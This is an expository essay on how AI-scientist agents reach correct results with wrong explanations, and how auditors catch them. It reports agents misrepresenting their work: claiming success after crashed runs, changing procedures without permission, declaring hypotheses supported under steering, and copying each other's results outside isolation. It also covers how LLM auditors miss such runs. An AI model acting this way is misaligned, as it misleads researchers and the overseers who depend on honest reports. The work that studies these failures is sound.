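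Taken strictly, the argument of Oreskes and colleagues applies to every claim about nature, whether a person or a machine makes it, and they accept this. Rykiel (1996) found the literature on ecological models split between people who considered validation essential and people who considered it impossible. The useful part of the argument is that a model becomes more credible as the observations that agree with it grow in number and variety. Rerunning one script on one dataset adds number but hardly any variety. A single test at a second hospital, with different doctors who choose treatments differently, would provide more evidence about kidney stones than a thousand reruns.

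### Wrong questions and wrong measures

In both the confounder and mediator cases, everyone agreed on the question, but sometimes the mistake comes earlier, when the question is formulated. The statistician George Box, quoted in the statistics magazine Significance, distinguished a "big approximation" from a small one. The big approximation is between the problem someone wants to solve and the problem the statistician writes down, and the small one is in solving the written problem. An audit mostly checks the small approximation.

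Statistics students learn about two kinds of error in hypothesis testing: seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Kimball (1957), in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*, added a third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem," and drew most of the examples from experience.

In one case, an engineer gave a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes, from 25.6 down to 0.7, explained that the method couldn't detect anything smaller, and asked how to estimate the average and the spread. The statistician recommended a paper on samples that are cut off at one end. But the 19 sizes were diameters the engineer had used in an experiment. The engineer had let a powder settle in liquid and worked out what percentage of the particles were larger than each diameter. Those percentages were the real data, and the list didn't include them. The mistake came to light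 only because one of the engineer's intermediate results fell outside the range of a table in the paper. With slightly different numbers, the engineer might have done every step of the calculation correctly and published a wrong answer.

Kimball blames poor communication between a researcher who leaves things out and a statistician who doesn't ask, and recommends patient questioning. The system in the honesty study received one sentence from a person and turned it into a count of refusals without any clarifying questions.

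That count also fails on construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what its users say it measures. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be reported without interpretation. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can answer that it may measure academic ambition, which fits the same scores because ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

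To distinguish anxiety from ambition, Cronbach and Meehl turn to other predictions. An anxious student should also sweat at a threat to their finances, while an ambitious one might not. They then imagine that the scores correlate with other students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking (0.55), but have almost no relation to social class or career aims. With these results, ambition looks unlikely. The meaning of "anxiety" comes from a network of such connections, and a test counts as a measure of anxiety if its scores relate to other variables as the network predicts.

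The honesty score would do badly in such a test, because a model instructed to pretend not to know things would become less honest but score higher. The logs of the original experiment would not show this, because nobody gave the model that instruction in that experiment.

Cronbach and Meehl also write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The share of "I don't know" replies is a good measure of how often a model declines to answer. The inference from declining to honesty needs support, and it appears in the paper's title, not in the evaluation script. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists carry out the tests that Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that results from an invalid measure are uninformative even when they replicate. Human researchers use unvalidated measures often enough that AI systems could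 have learned the practice from them.

### What it takes to detect a conceptual error

An auditor would need different things to find different conceptual errors. The kidney-stone data and the honesty study can illustrate each case, with a few changes to the kidney-stone paper.

| What detection needs | Kidney stones | Humility tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the explanation with data already in the artifacts | The paper says B won because it works better on stones of every size. The size column shows the opposite. | The paper implies that the model learned when to admit ignorance. The saved replies show that it is right equally often when it does answer. |
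| A further run or new data | Nobody recorded stone size. | Nobody tested whether the model can still produce the answers it withholds. |
| Domain knowledge | Doctors often take the size of a stone into account when they choose a treatment. | A model can learn to copy refusals without learning which questions it can't answer. |
| A judgement of what someone meant or what matters | Does "better" include pain and time in hospital? | Did the person who wrote the prompt want fewer lies or fewer mistakes? |

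The identical-artifacts argument doesn't apply to errors in the top row. For these errors, the files contradict the explanation, and a patient enough auditor could discover this from the files alone. Auditors miss them because they usually trace the numbers in the paper back to the files, and the number that would refute the explanation isn't in the paper, so somebody has to think of calculating it.

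When detecting an error requires a new run, the time and effort involved depend heavily on the field. An auditor with access to the model could ask it the withheld questions again in an afternoon. A randomised trial of two kidney-stone treatments takes years, and patients have to agree to take part. If the missing variable is in the hospital's old notes, someone may be able to recover it with much less work.

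Another of Kimball's cases shows how specific the domain knowledge needed to find an error can be. A geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by gamma rays with those caused by neutrons. About 7% of the neutron dose was gamma radiation, so the geneticist subtracted 7% from the dose before giving the data to a statistician, who fitted the lines correctly. But the mutations caused by that 7% were still in the count. The word "corrected" beside the neutron doses would reassure most auditors. Kimball thought the statistician needed only enough physics to ask what the correction was.

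People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what they mean. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who use the word "aggressiveness" differently, one for open attacks on other people and the other for repressed hostility as well. The same evidence convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a larger share of recorded Covid-19 cases were fatal in Italy than in China early in the pandemic, but within every age group the share was larger in China. The overall figure is useful for planning for the total number of deaths among Italian patients, while comparing how patients of the same age fared in the two countries requires the figures by age. A paper that addresses only the question "Where was Covid deadlier?" therefore leaves unclear what statisticians call its estimand,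 the exact quantity it sets out to estimate.

An error can fall into several of these groups, as the mistaken title of the honesty study does. Errors can also change groups when the records improve. For example, a urologist might guess that the "size" column gives the size before treatment, but a note in the file would let anyone check.

### Would reading the paper help?

The manuscript has the same limit as the artifacts if software writes it from them with no other information about the study. Two worlds with identical artifacts will then lead to the same paper, or to the same range of possible papers if the software involves chance, so a reader of the paper can't tell the two worlds apart any better than an auditor of the files can.

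*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* collected 22 papers on errors in 17 scientific fields. Together, these papers identified problems in 294 studies, including leakage in every field. The true number of affected studies is probably higher, because most of the papers examined only the text of the studies, and code can contain errors that the text doesn't show.

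A human author can sometimes add information to a paper that isn't in any file. A surgeon writing up the kidney-stone data could mention that patients with large stones usually had open surgery. This would settle which calculation to use, at least if there was nothing like the scanner problem. But the surgeon knows this from working at the hospital, and could have recorded it equally well in a code comment. An AI system might write the same sentence because it fits the table, without any evidence about what the doctors did. A reader would then want the trace, to see whether the system found the fact in a hospital document or made it up.

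The limits of artifacts are a reason to ask where a reviewer's outside knowledge will come from. The same question arises when a reviewer reads the manuscript, so these limits don't justify going back to reviewing the manuscript alone.

### Auditors with knowledge of their own

An AI auditor might supply that knowledge, since language models are trained on a great deal of medical and statistical writing. Given a table about kidney stones, a good one would probably flag that doctors can measure a stone before choosing a treatment, and that someone should check whether they did so here. This is consistent with the identical-artifacts argument, which limits only verdicts based on the artifacts alone. The additional knowledge can come from a person or a machine. An AI auditor that reasons like this is doing conceptual review, and may do it better than a human statistician who knows nothing about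 kidneys.

The kidney-stone data are an easy test because they appear in so many lessons on Simpson's paradox that a model may recognise them. A new dataset with an unfamiliar third variable would be a fairer test.

An auditor may also miss errors because it shares the blind spots of the system that produced the work. Eigner and colleagues warn of this risk when the two have the same training, and they suggest repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer. Suppose an AI scientist system chooses a bad measure in 10% of its studies, and an auditor overlooks a fifth of bad measures. If the auditor's lapses are independent of the system's, about 2% of studies will have an undetected bad measure. If the auditor is a copy of the system and accepts the same measures for the same reasons, the figure could be close to 10%, and each of those studies would come with a favourable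 report. Human reviewers can share a blind spot too, as psychology's unvalidated measures suggest, so replacing the auditor with a person does not guarantee that bad measures will be caught.

Some of the necessary knowledge is not in any model's training data. The staff of a particular hospital may be the only people who know when they measured the stones, and only the person who wrote "more honest" knows what they wanted. Eigner and colleagues note that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the results will show no sign of a problem, and only a human who knows the intended meaning will notice. An AI auditor could ask that person, much as Kimball wanted statisticians to do, but it would first have to realise that "honest" could mean more than one thing.

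## Experiments in which correct results came with wrong explanations

Some conceptual errors contradict data already in a study's files, so an auditor can find them by checking what the explanation implies against that data. An experiment in *Position* (Eulig, 2026) produced errors of this kind. AI agents had to find a way to tell two kinds of particle apart and report what they found. Eulig judged each result separately from any explanation of why it occurred. In 7 of 28 attempts, the result was correct but the explanation was wrong.

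### Muons and electrons in ice

Physicists can study neutrinos with light detectors in glacial ice. A fast charged particle crossing the ice emits a flash of Cherenkov light, and a detector module records when each photon arrives. Eulig's agents received a simulation of one module, built with the physics software Geant4. They had to find out whether they could use arrival times alone to distinguish an electron's flash from that of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron.

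A muon travels in a straight line for 100 metres or more and emits light at a fixed angle to its path, so only light from a short stretch of the path reaches the module directly. Photons from that stretch arrive within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of each other. A few photons arrive later, either because the ice scattered them or because they came from electrons that the muon knocked loose. An electron instead sets off a cascade of secondary particles within a few metres, but the cascade's light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

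A sound way to use this difference is the early-photon fraction:

f_early(W) = (photons arriving less than W after the first one) / (all photons in the event)

If four of an event's ten photons, including the first, arrive within the first nanosecond, the fraction for W = 1 nanosecond is 0.4. In the simulation, with the module 10 metres from the particle's path, this fraction averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The average was also higher for muons at 20 metres. At 25 metres, only about four photons per event reached the module, and the averages (0.428 and 0.418) were too close to distinguish even with roughly 500 events per particle.

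A more obvious measure is the standard deviation of the arrival times within an event. It is 2 to 4 nanoseconds larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres, but about equal for the two particles at 10 metres. Someone who tested it only at 20 metres would wrongly think it worked in general.

### Results under four sets of instructions

Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 of the attempts, five under each of four prompts. Each agent could write and run its own analysis code, and each simulation run produced 50 events.

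| Prompt | What the agents received | Agents whose main measure was sound | Right result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The question and the simulation | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Five steps | The same question, three fixed distances, and a procedure that included challenging their own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Formula given | The early-photon fraction and the physics behind it | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
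| Misleading background | Instructions to compute both measures, with a false statement that more of an electron's light comes early | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Eulig counted an attempt in the last column if its result held but its explanation was faulty. A result held if rerunning the agent's method on the agent's own data, at the distances the agent cited as evidence, reproduced what it claimed. An explanation was faulty if it contradicted the agent's own data or if the agent presented it as general based on only one or two distances. "Correct" therefore means roughly that the result was reproducible, not that the method was the best way to identify a muon.

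Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro then made one attempt each with every prompt, and three of the eight attempts met both conditions. In another attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the particles were almost completely separated at 10 metres. Eulig recomputed the AUC, the chance that the measure ranks a random muon event and a random electron event in the right order, and got 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5. That attempt doesn't count because its result was wrong. The abstract of *Position* on the ICML conference's website gives four of eight, presumably because it includes this attempt.

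All the agents given the formula confirmed that it works, chose a window of 0.5 or 1 nanosecond, and warned that the measure looked unreliable at 25 metres. So the model could carry out and criticise the right analysis, but none of the five open-ended agents came up with it.

The absence of wrong explanations under the five-step prompt is less encouraging than it looks, because four of the five agents never said why their final method should work. Three of them counted photons, which doesn't answer a question about arrival times, and one used a statistical classifier. All five had calculated some version of the early-photon fraction, but four tried only windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, and the difference is clearest with windows between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds. Two agents correctly explained that knocked-loose electrons produce the muon's late photons, but neither chose the narrow window that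 this explanation calls for. Both Gemini models gave wrong explanations under the same five steps.

### A window that grew with the photon count

The three open-ended agents that went wrong had noticed that early light matters, but they measured the fraction of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range, from its first photon to its last, instead of in a fixed window. At 10 metres this fraction averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separated the two strongly. The agents concluded that electrons concentrate more of their light at the start, and one attributed this to the compact cascade.

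The real cause was the number of photons. At 10 metres, the median electron event had 114 photons and the median muon event had 14. An event with more photons is more likely to have at least one that arrives very late, and this lengthens the window, which is a quarter of the time between the first and last photons. If an electron's last photon arrives 200 nanoseconds after its first, the window is 50 nanoseconds long and covers nearly the whole cascade. If a muon's last photon arrives after 40 nanoseconds, the window is only 10 nanoseconds long and misses more of the late photons, so the muon scores lower.

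At 25 metres, both particles produce about four photons per event, and their averages were equal at 0.51. In a larger sample pooled from other attempts, the order reversed, with averages of 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons. A fixed-window calculation, which none of the three agents made, shows that the explanation was already false at 10 metres, where the result looked best. On the same events, 37% of a muon's photons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with only 17% of an electron's.

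All three noticed that the separation faded with distance and limited their claims to short range, but they were wrong about why the method worked.

These cases depend on how one reads the agents' words. Each agent led with a different measure, such as the median arrival time, and reported the relative fraction alongside it. If "early" means "in the first quarter of the event", more of an electron's light does come early at 10 metres. Eulig reads the statements as claims about the physics of the flash. That seems fair when the agent offers a compact cascade as the reason, but three of the four cases from the main model depend on this reading.

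### Explanations that the agents' own tables contradicted

In the other four cases, the agents chose measures based on the spread. One of these agents had received the misleading background. Like the other four agents with that prompt, it checked the false statement about electrons against its data and rejected it. It then chose the spread as the best measure, explaining that the muon's long path produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. It also dismissed the early-photon fraction because it considered the direction of the difference unreliable, although its table showed a higher fraction for muons at all three distances with the 1-nanosecond window.

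Gemini 2.5 Flash, working through the five steps, predicted that electrons would have the wider spread at every distance. They did at 10 metres, but in its own runs at 20 and 25 metres, muons had the wider spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the reverse and proposed treating any event at 10 metres with a spread above 3.79 nanoseconds as a muon. In its data, electrons averaged 5.98 nanoseconds at that distance and muons 4.27, so the rule would mostly have selected electrons.

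An auditor who only checked the report against the code and the numbers against the files would mark the 6.73 as verified. To find the error, the auditor has to work out what a 10-to-15-nanosecond spread would look like in the table and check whether it is there. The relative-window cases take more work because the number that refutes the explanation isn't in any table. An auditor would have to think of using the fixed window and compute the fraction from the saved photon times.

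The explanation for the spread is also wrong where the measure works. Eulig removed the latest 5% of photons from each event, and the muons' average spread fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds at 10 metres and from 11.4 to 5.0 at 25 metres. Most of the spread therefore comes from a few late photons rather than from the length of the path. Nobody could see this from the agents' tables, and the idea of removing the latest photons comes from knowing what produces them.

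### Two checks on an explanation

Eulig proposes a regime-shift check, which tests an agent's explanation under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it. The checker writes down the explanation, derives a directional prediction from it ("muons will have the wider spread at 10 metres"), and compares the prediction with data from the new conditions. If the prediction fails, a person reviews the claim before anyone accepts it. The check needs only the agent's claim and a trusted source of data, such as the simulator. It flagged the four cases based on the spread, using simulations the agents had already run.

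The relative-window cases need a different check, because the agents had limited their claims to short range. Eulig's companion recomputation applies a measure already known to be sound to the same data, to test whether the explanation still holds. In these cases, the fixed window showed muons ahead instead of electrons. The check is quick and needs no new run, but someone must already know the right measure, so it suits replications and textbook problems and is little help with a real discovery.

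The two checks together flagged all seven cases. Eulig designed them after classifying the attempts, so this result shows only that they fit those cases.

Passing a test of its predictions is weak evidence for an explanation, because a wrong explanation can make correct predictions. For example, someone at 20 metres could have attributed the muons' wider spread to their long paths. With enough data, that explanation would pass a test at 25 metres because muons have the wider spread at both distances, even though the stragglers are the real cause.

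Failing a check isn't conclusive either when data are scarce. At 25 metres, electrons had the higher early-photon fraction in 11 of 26 single runs, so an agent with the right measure and the right explanation would have failed a one-run check at that distance about 42% of the time. Chance also helped to catch one of the four cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the misleading background, called the spread a robust measure even though its own run at 25 metres showed the wrong order. Across all the runs, muons do have the wider spread at that distance, so the explanation would have passed with a larger sample.

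*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) scored predictions and explanations separately from the start. Agents running in Claude Code received measurements from simulated worlds whose laws differ slightly from familiar ones. For instance, gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. Each agent proposed a law, and Chauhan tested whether that law predicted unseen motion and whether it matched the simulation's actual law.

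In five worlds with an altered law of drag (the resistance that slows a moving object), all five proposed laws predicted well enough to pass, but only one was right. One agent's fit suggested that drag grew with speed to the power 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler, and still passed both prediction tests. These results show that a test on unseen data can miss a wrong law when that law predicts nearly the same motion as the right one. With gravity, by contrast, four of five agents found roughly the right exponent, but only one of the five predicted the orbits accurately, perhaps because small errors build up over several orbits. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and just two of the completed ones used familiar laws, so the results don't show whether familiarity caused the mistakes.

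### Newer models and altered data

Eulig's samples are too small to estimate how common wrong explanations are, and Eulig claims only that they occur. If each agent had a 40% chance of finding the sound measure, five agents would all miss it about 8% of the time. All the evidence comes from one simulation. Eulig alone classified the attempts, after the fact, though anyone can recompute the measures from the published data. The Gemini agents ran in different software from the Claude agents, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

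The models in Eulig's experiment have since been superseded. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, got their correct answers from the data. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and edited the data behind each one, sometimes removing the evidence for the correct answer and sometimes reversing it so that it favoured a different option. They ran the same agents on every version.

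With the original data, three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy. Without data, they still scored 83%. The models met all three of these conditions in only 41% of attempts: they answered correctly with the original data, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. On this combined measure, Opus 5.5 scored 35% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene that was the correct answer. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer.

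Prior knowledge seems to have caused much of the problem. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes, agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, though a biologist might also distrust data that contradict established biology. The multiple-choice format matters too, because an agent could still rule out the other options after the evidence for the right one was removed.

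Zhang and Li prove that an evaluator who sees only one run cannot tell whether its answer depended on the data, however complete the trace, because two agents could behave identically on the original file and differently on an altered one. This applies the identical-artifacts argument to the agent instead of the world. An auditor who still has access to the agent can edit the file and run the agent again. Zhang and Li did not test whether explanations were true, but their method is useful for auditing them.

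Zhang and Li asked a language model to grade runs on reversed data, giving it the original answer key and a condensed record of each run. When they compared a run that had followed the data with one that had not, the model had scored the first higher only about 12% of the time. It did much better when they asked it to grade whether the answer followed from the evidence, which suggests that the usual instructions caused much of the problem.

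### Reasoning traces from eight fields

In a much larger study of how agents reach their conclusions, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and precipitates. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

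The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and draw links between them. If an agent proposed silver, added chloride to check, saw no precipitate and dropped silver, the labelled trace would contain a loop from hypothesis to test to update. The trace of an agent that proposed silver and then reported it without checking would contain a hypothesis with no link to a test.

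| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It made a claim and never tested it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence against it is clear (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*). This slightly overstates the finding, since about a quarter of the study's traces contain such a change.

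The percentages count traces in which a pattern occurs, so 68% is the share of traces where agents ignored some evidence, not the share of evidence they ignored. Unused results were most common in the procedural tasks (82%) and least common in those that required hypotheses (60%). Some of these patterns can be harmless. An agent setting up a simulation may look up a property it turns out not to need, and one whose first guess is right may have no belief to update. The untested claims are more worrying, since they rose to 63% in the tasks that called for testing. Comparable figures from human chemists would help in interpreting these results, because people's notes contain unused measurements too.

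On 25 traces, the language model's labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the labels describe only the reasoning that an agent wrote down, which may not be what produced its answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better software around the model won't fix these habits. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple software arrangements, which differed mainly in how the agent wrote its tool calls. Eulig's five steps changed the procedure itself, and the main model's behaviour changed with it. Ríos-García and colleagues also tried a stronger intervention, in which an agent started with part of a successful earlier run in its history. In tasks that required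 hypotheses, this helped only when the agent was given almost all of the earlier run.

The study shows that an auditor who knows little about the subject can still tell from a trace that a test is missing. The trace is less useful when a test was run but measured the wrong thing, as in the honesty study.

### Experiments too small for the claim

A related error occurs when the agent runs a real test under conditions that can't settle the question. Ding and colleagues observe that research agents check that an experiment ran and a result changed, but rarely check that the groups differed only in the thing being tested. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in 30 attempts by AI agents to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers. Each agent worked from a structured summary of the paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods and expected results.

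Thirteen attempts had none of the faults they looked for. The most common fault was leaving out part of the experiment, which happened in 16 attempts. In six, the agent changed the procedure without permission, and in five it lost or replaced an essential part of the method or the comparison. Checking code and logs against the summary can reveal most of these faults. In one attempt, all nine runs on simulated robots crashed, but the report still claimed success at continuous control, based on a much simpler task.

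Yu and colleagues found four attempts in which working at a small scale had reversed the original paper's conclusion. One involved the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that outperforms older networks only if it is first trained on a very large collection of images. The agent skipped that stage and trained it on a small dataset, where the older networks won. Suppose the agent had reported its method accurately and concluded that transformers are worse at classifying images. The code would match its write-up and a rerun would give the same ranking, but the experiment would provide little evidence about transformers trained at the scale in the original claim.

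The four cases are not clean examples of this error, though, because all of them were also incomplete. The Vision Transformer and PEGASUS, a text summariser, were run without their preliminary training, which changed the method as well as the scale. For SimCLR, a way of training image models without labels, the comparison methods never ran. The agent only showed that SimCLR did better than chance, so there was no ranking to reverse. That leaves U-Net, a network for outlining structures in medical images, where a shallower version beat the full one on a small sample.

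Yu and colleagues sorted faults into types partly by searching for phrases, such as "baseline" followed by "outperform", but an honest report of a negative result could contain the same words. The fault may also lie in the assignment rather than the agent's choices. The one summary they print in full, for a text-retrieval method, specifies a reduced-scale reproduction on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory. If the other summaries set similar limits, some agents may have been unable to test the original claim.

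Yu and colleagues could recognise a reversed conclusion because they knew what the original papers had found. An auditor of a new study has no published ranking to compare it with, and in a small experiment, a method that needs more data to show its advantage can look the same as one that doesn't work. The auditor would have to know enough about the method to suspect this, and then pay for a larger run.

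## Experiments in which many AI analysts studied the same data

Most datasets allow several reasonable analyses, so an AI agent can report a doubtful result even with enough data and a sound method. The agent has to decide which cases to exclude, how to measure the outcome, which variables to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty. A complete set of these choices is called a specification. A paper that describes its analysis accurately can still mislead readers if another reasonable specification would have reversed the conclusion.

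Researchers can measure how much analytic choices matter by giving many analysts the same data and question and comparing the conclusions they reach independently. In one human study, 29 teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias, and nine did not.

Studies in which many human analysts examine the same data take months or years to organise, while AI agents can finish one in about a day. Researchers can also run controlled experiments on AI analysts by changing a few lines of their instructions and keeping everything else the same.

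### Five personas and an auditor

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse the red-card data and two other datasets, one from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers and one from surveys of American voters. They gave every agent a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, so that agents couldn't disagree just because they were estimating different things. Each agent then cleaned the data, chose a model, wrote the code and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis. Each agent ran on one of four language models and had one of five personas.

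| Persona | Instructions | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | No stated opinion | 23% |
| Positive | Assume that the hypothesis is true, but follow sound practice | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the most favourable specification that is still defensible | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, by any means, without mentioning it in the report | 57% |

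The auditor was a language model that read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate outputs. It rejected runs that invented results, estimated the wrong quantity or used unsuitable statistics. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

Conclusions still differed among the runs that passed. With the voter data, agents disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Their analyses differed in ordinary choices, such as how many variables to adjust for, what type of regression to use and whether to combine several election years.

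Runs with the most confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than runs with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the voter data and 66 for the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues had told the confirmation-seeking agents to search exhaustively and present the most supportive result as the main one, so these gaps show how far instructions can push an agent rather than how agents behave by default. The gap was much smaller between agents that merely believed or doubted the hypothesis.

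Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Because the auditor had the transcripts, it often noticed when an agent had searched through specifications or overstated its findings. But it passed 43% of the runs in which the agent was told to get a favourable result by any means. It also didn't reliably catch a simpler mistake, made in under 1% of runs, in which an agent declared the hypothesis supported although the effect pointed the other way, or the reverse. Bertran and colleagues corrected these errors with a few lines of ordinary code.

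### Agents with opinions but no orders

The researchers who proposed the m-value, a measure of how unusual a result is among the possible analyses, tried a milder form of steering. Their agents studied four questions, including whether immigration affects public support for welfare and whether coffee affects health. For each question, the researchers gave 20 agents one belief and 20 the opposite belief, for a total of 160 analyses. The anti-immigration prompt, for example, described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws. Both it and the pro-immigration prompt ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously. Neither prompt asked for a particular conclusion, yet the two groups reported different and often opposite findings.

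The design gave these beliefs many opportunities to influence the results. In each of ten rounds, an agent was reminded of its perspective and then fitted ten specifications. It then chose one of the 100 as its main finding.

The beliefs affected both the search and the final choice. In the immigration data, an agent could measure immigration by the stock of migrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (recent net migration). Analyses of the stock tended to find that immigration reduces support for welfare, and analyses of the flow tended to find the opposite. The odds that a specification used the flow were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents. Both are reasonable measures of immigration, but a country whose migrants arrived decades ago can have a large stock and hardly any flow.

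Most of the individual analyses passed review. After a reviewing agent repaired errors in the statistics, a model from a different company checked each analysis for serious flaws and passed 86%. Human experts with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40 analyses, three experts to each, and at least two of the three passed 78% of the sample.

These reviewers received a structured summary of the chosen specification instead of the trace, so they couldn't see the other 99 specifications the agent had tried. They were also told to accept any choice that a competent researcher could defend. The pass rates therefore show that the analyses look sound when judged individually, but not how many would have passed if the reviewers had seen the search.

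The researchers also reshuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which should leave no systematic relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The gap between the two groups of agents remained. With only about 107 combinations of country and year, some random patterns would have remained after the reshuffling. An agent with 100 attempts had a good chance of finding a favorable one.

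Newer models seem harder to influence in this way. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the same immigration surveys. An anti-immigration persona changed the methods the agents chose but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, also report that the latest models appear to resist personas. The task may explain part of the difference, because the earlier agents had to pick one specification from 100, and a belief has more influence on that choice than on an average of all the estimates.

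Explicitly asking Claude Code for supportive findings had a much larger effect. The share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. An agent needs a rule for turning a set of estimates into a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six to be negative and statistically significant. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code left this rule out rather than adopting a more lenient one. An auditor who traced every number in such a report to the output files would find them all correct. The error is in the step from the numbers to the conclusion, and an auditor could find it by checking whether there was a rule.

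### The m-value

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect. It treats the analysis as fixed and imagines new data. The m-value does the reverse, by treating the data as fixed and imagining new analyses. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a collection of acceptable ones, then

m = 2 × min{P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀)}

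Suppose agents produce 200 acceptable analyses, and three of them give an estimate at least as high as the one in a paper. The upper tail is 3/200, or 0.015, and doubling it to allow for equally extreme results in the other direction gives m = 0.03. A low m-value means that few acceptable analyses would have given a result as extreme as the paper's.

In the Agentic Bootstrap procedure, agents with supportive, opposed and neutral personas study the question, software records every specification they try, and a reviewing model removes those with serious errors. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 of about 6,000 specifications and cost roughly $100. About 71% of the remaining specifications gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. That range was 2.8 times as wide as the average margin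 of uncertainty reported by a single analysis, so someone who read only one analysis would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams that had studied the same question. If the teams had picked specifications at random from the collection, about 5% of their m-values would have been below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

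This pattern could mean that the human analysts selected striking results. It could also mean that they used methods the agents didn't, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that none of the agents' analyses used. An expert with a better method than everyone else's would also have a low m-value.

Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on which analyses are in the collection. In the example above, suppose someone adds 100 analyses by agents with a persona that favours high estimates, and 12 of these give estimates at least as high as the paper's. The upper tail becomes 15/300, and m rises from 0.03 to 0.10, although neither the paper nor the data has changed. The researchers who proposed the measure accept that it is meaningful only relative to a stated collection. They also rebuilt their collection with a different agent and model, and for 93% of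 the human results the two versions gave the same result on whether m was below 0.05.

That is good evidence that the number is stable, but it can be stable even when most agents chose the wrong analysis. If most of them pooled the kidney-stone patients when they should have compared patients with stones of similar size, the correct analysis would be the unusual one.

### 150 agents and ten years of trades

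In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) repeated a study in which 164 human teams tested hypotheses about financial markets. They gave 150 Claude agents every trade and price quote for a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024, about 7 billion rows. Each agent had to choose a measure for each of six market properties, such as trading volume, and estimate how much it had changed per year. The agents worked in isolated containers because in trial runs without isolation they had found and copied each other's results.

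Trading volume produced the clearest disagreement. Agents that measured it in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Every agent's estimate was statistically significant. Both answers are right because fewer shares changed hands at a higher average price, so more data or more careful code would not have resolved the disagreement. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation among the agents' estimates.

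Some choices were less visible because a reader could easily take them for details of the calculation. For example, some agents measured market efficiency by whether one price movement helps to predict the next. They got a typical trend of +1.6% a year if they ignored the sign of the correlation and −0.6% if they kept it.

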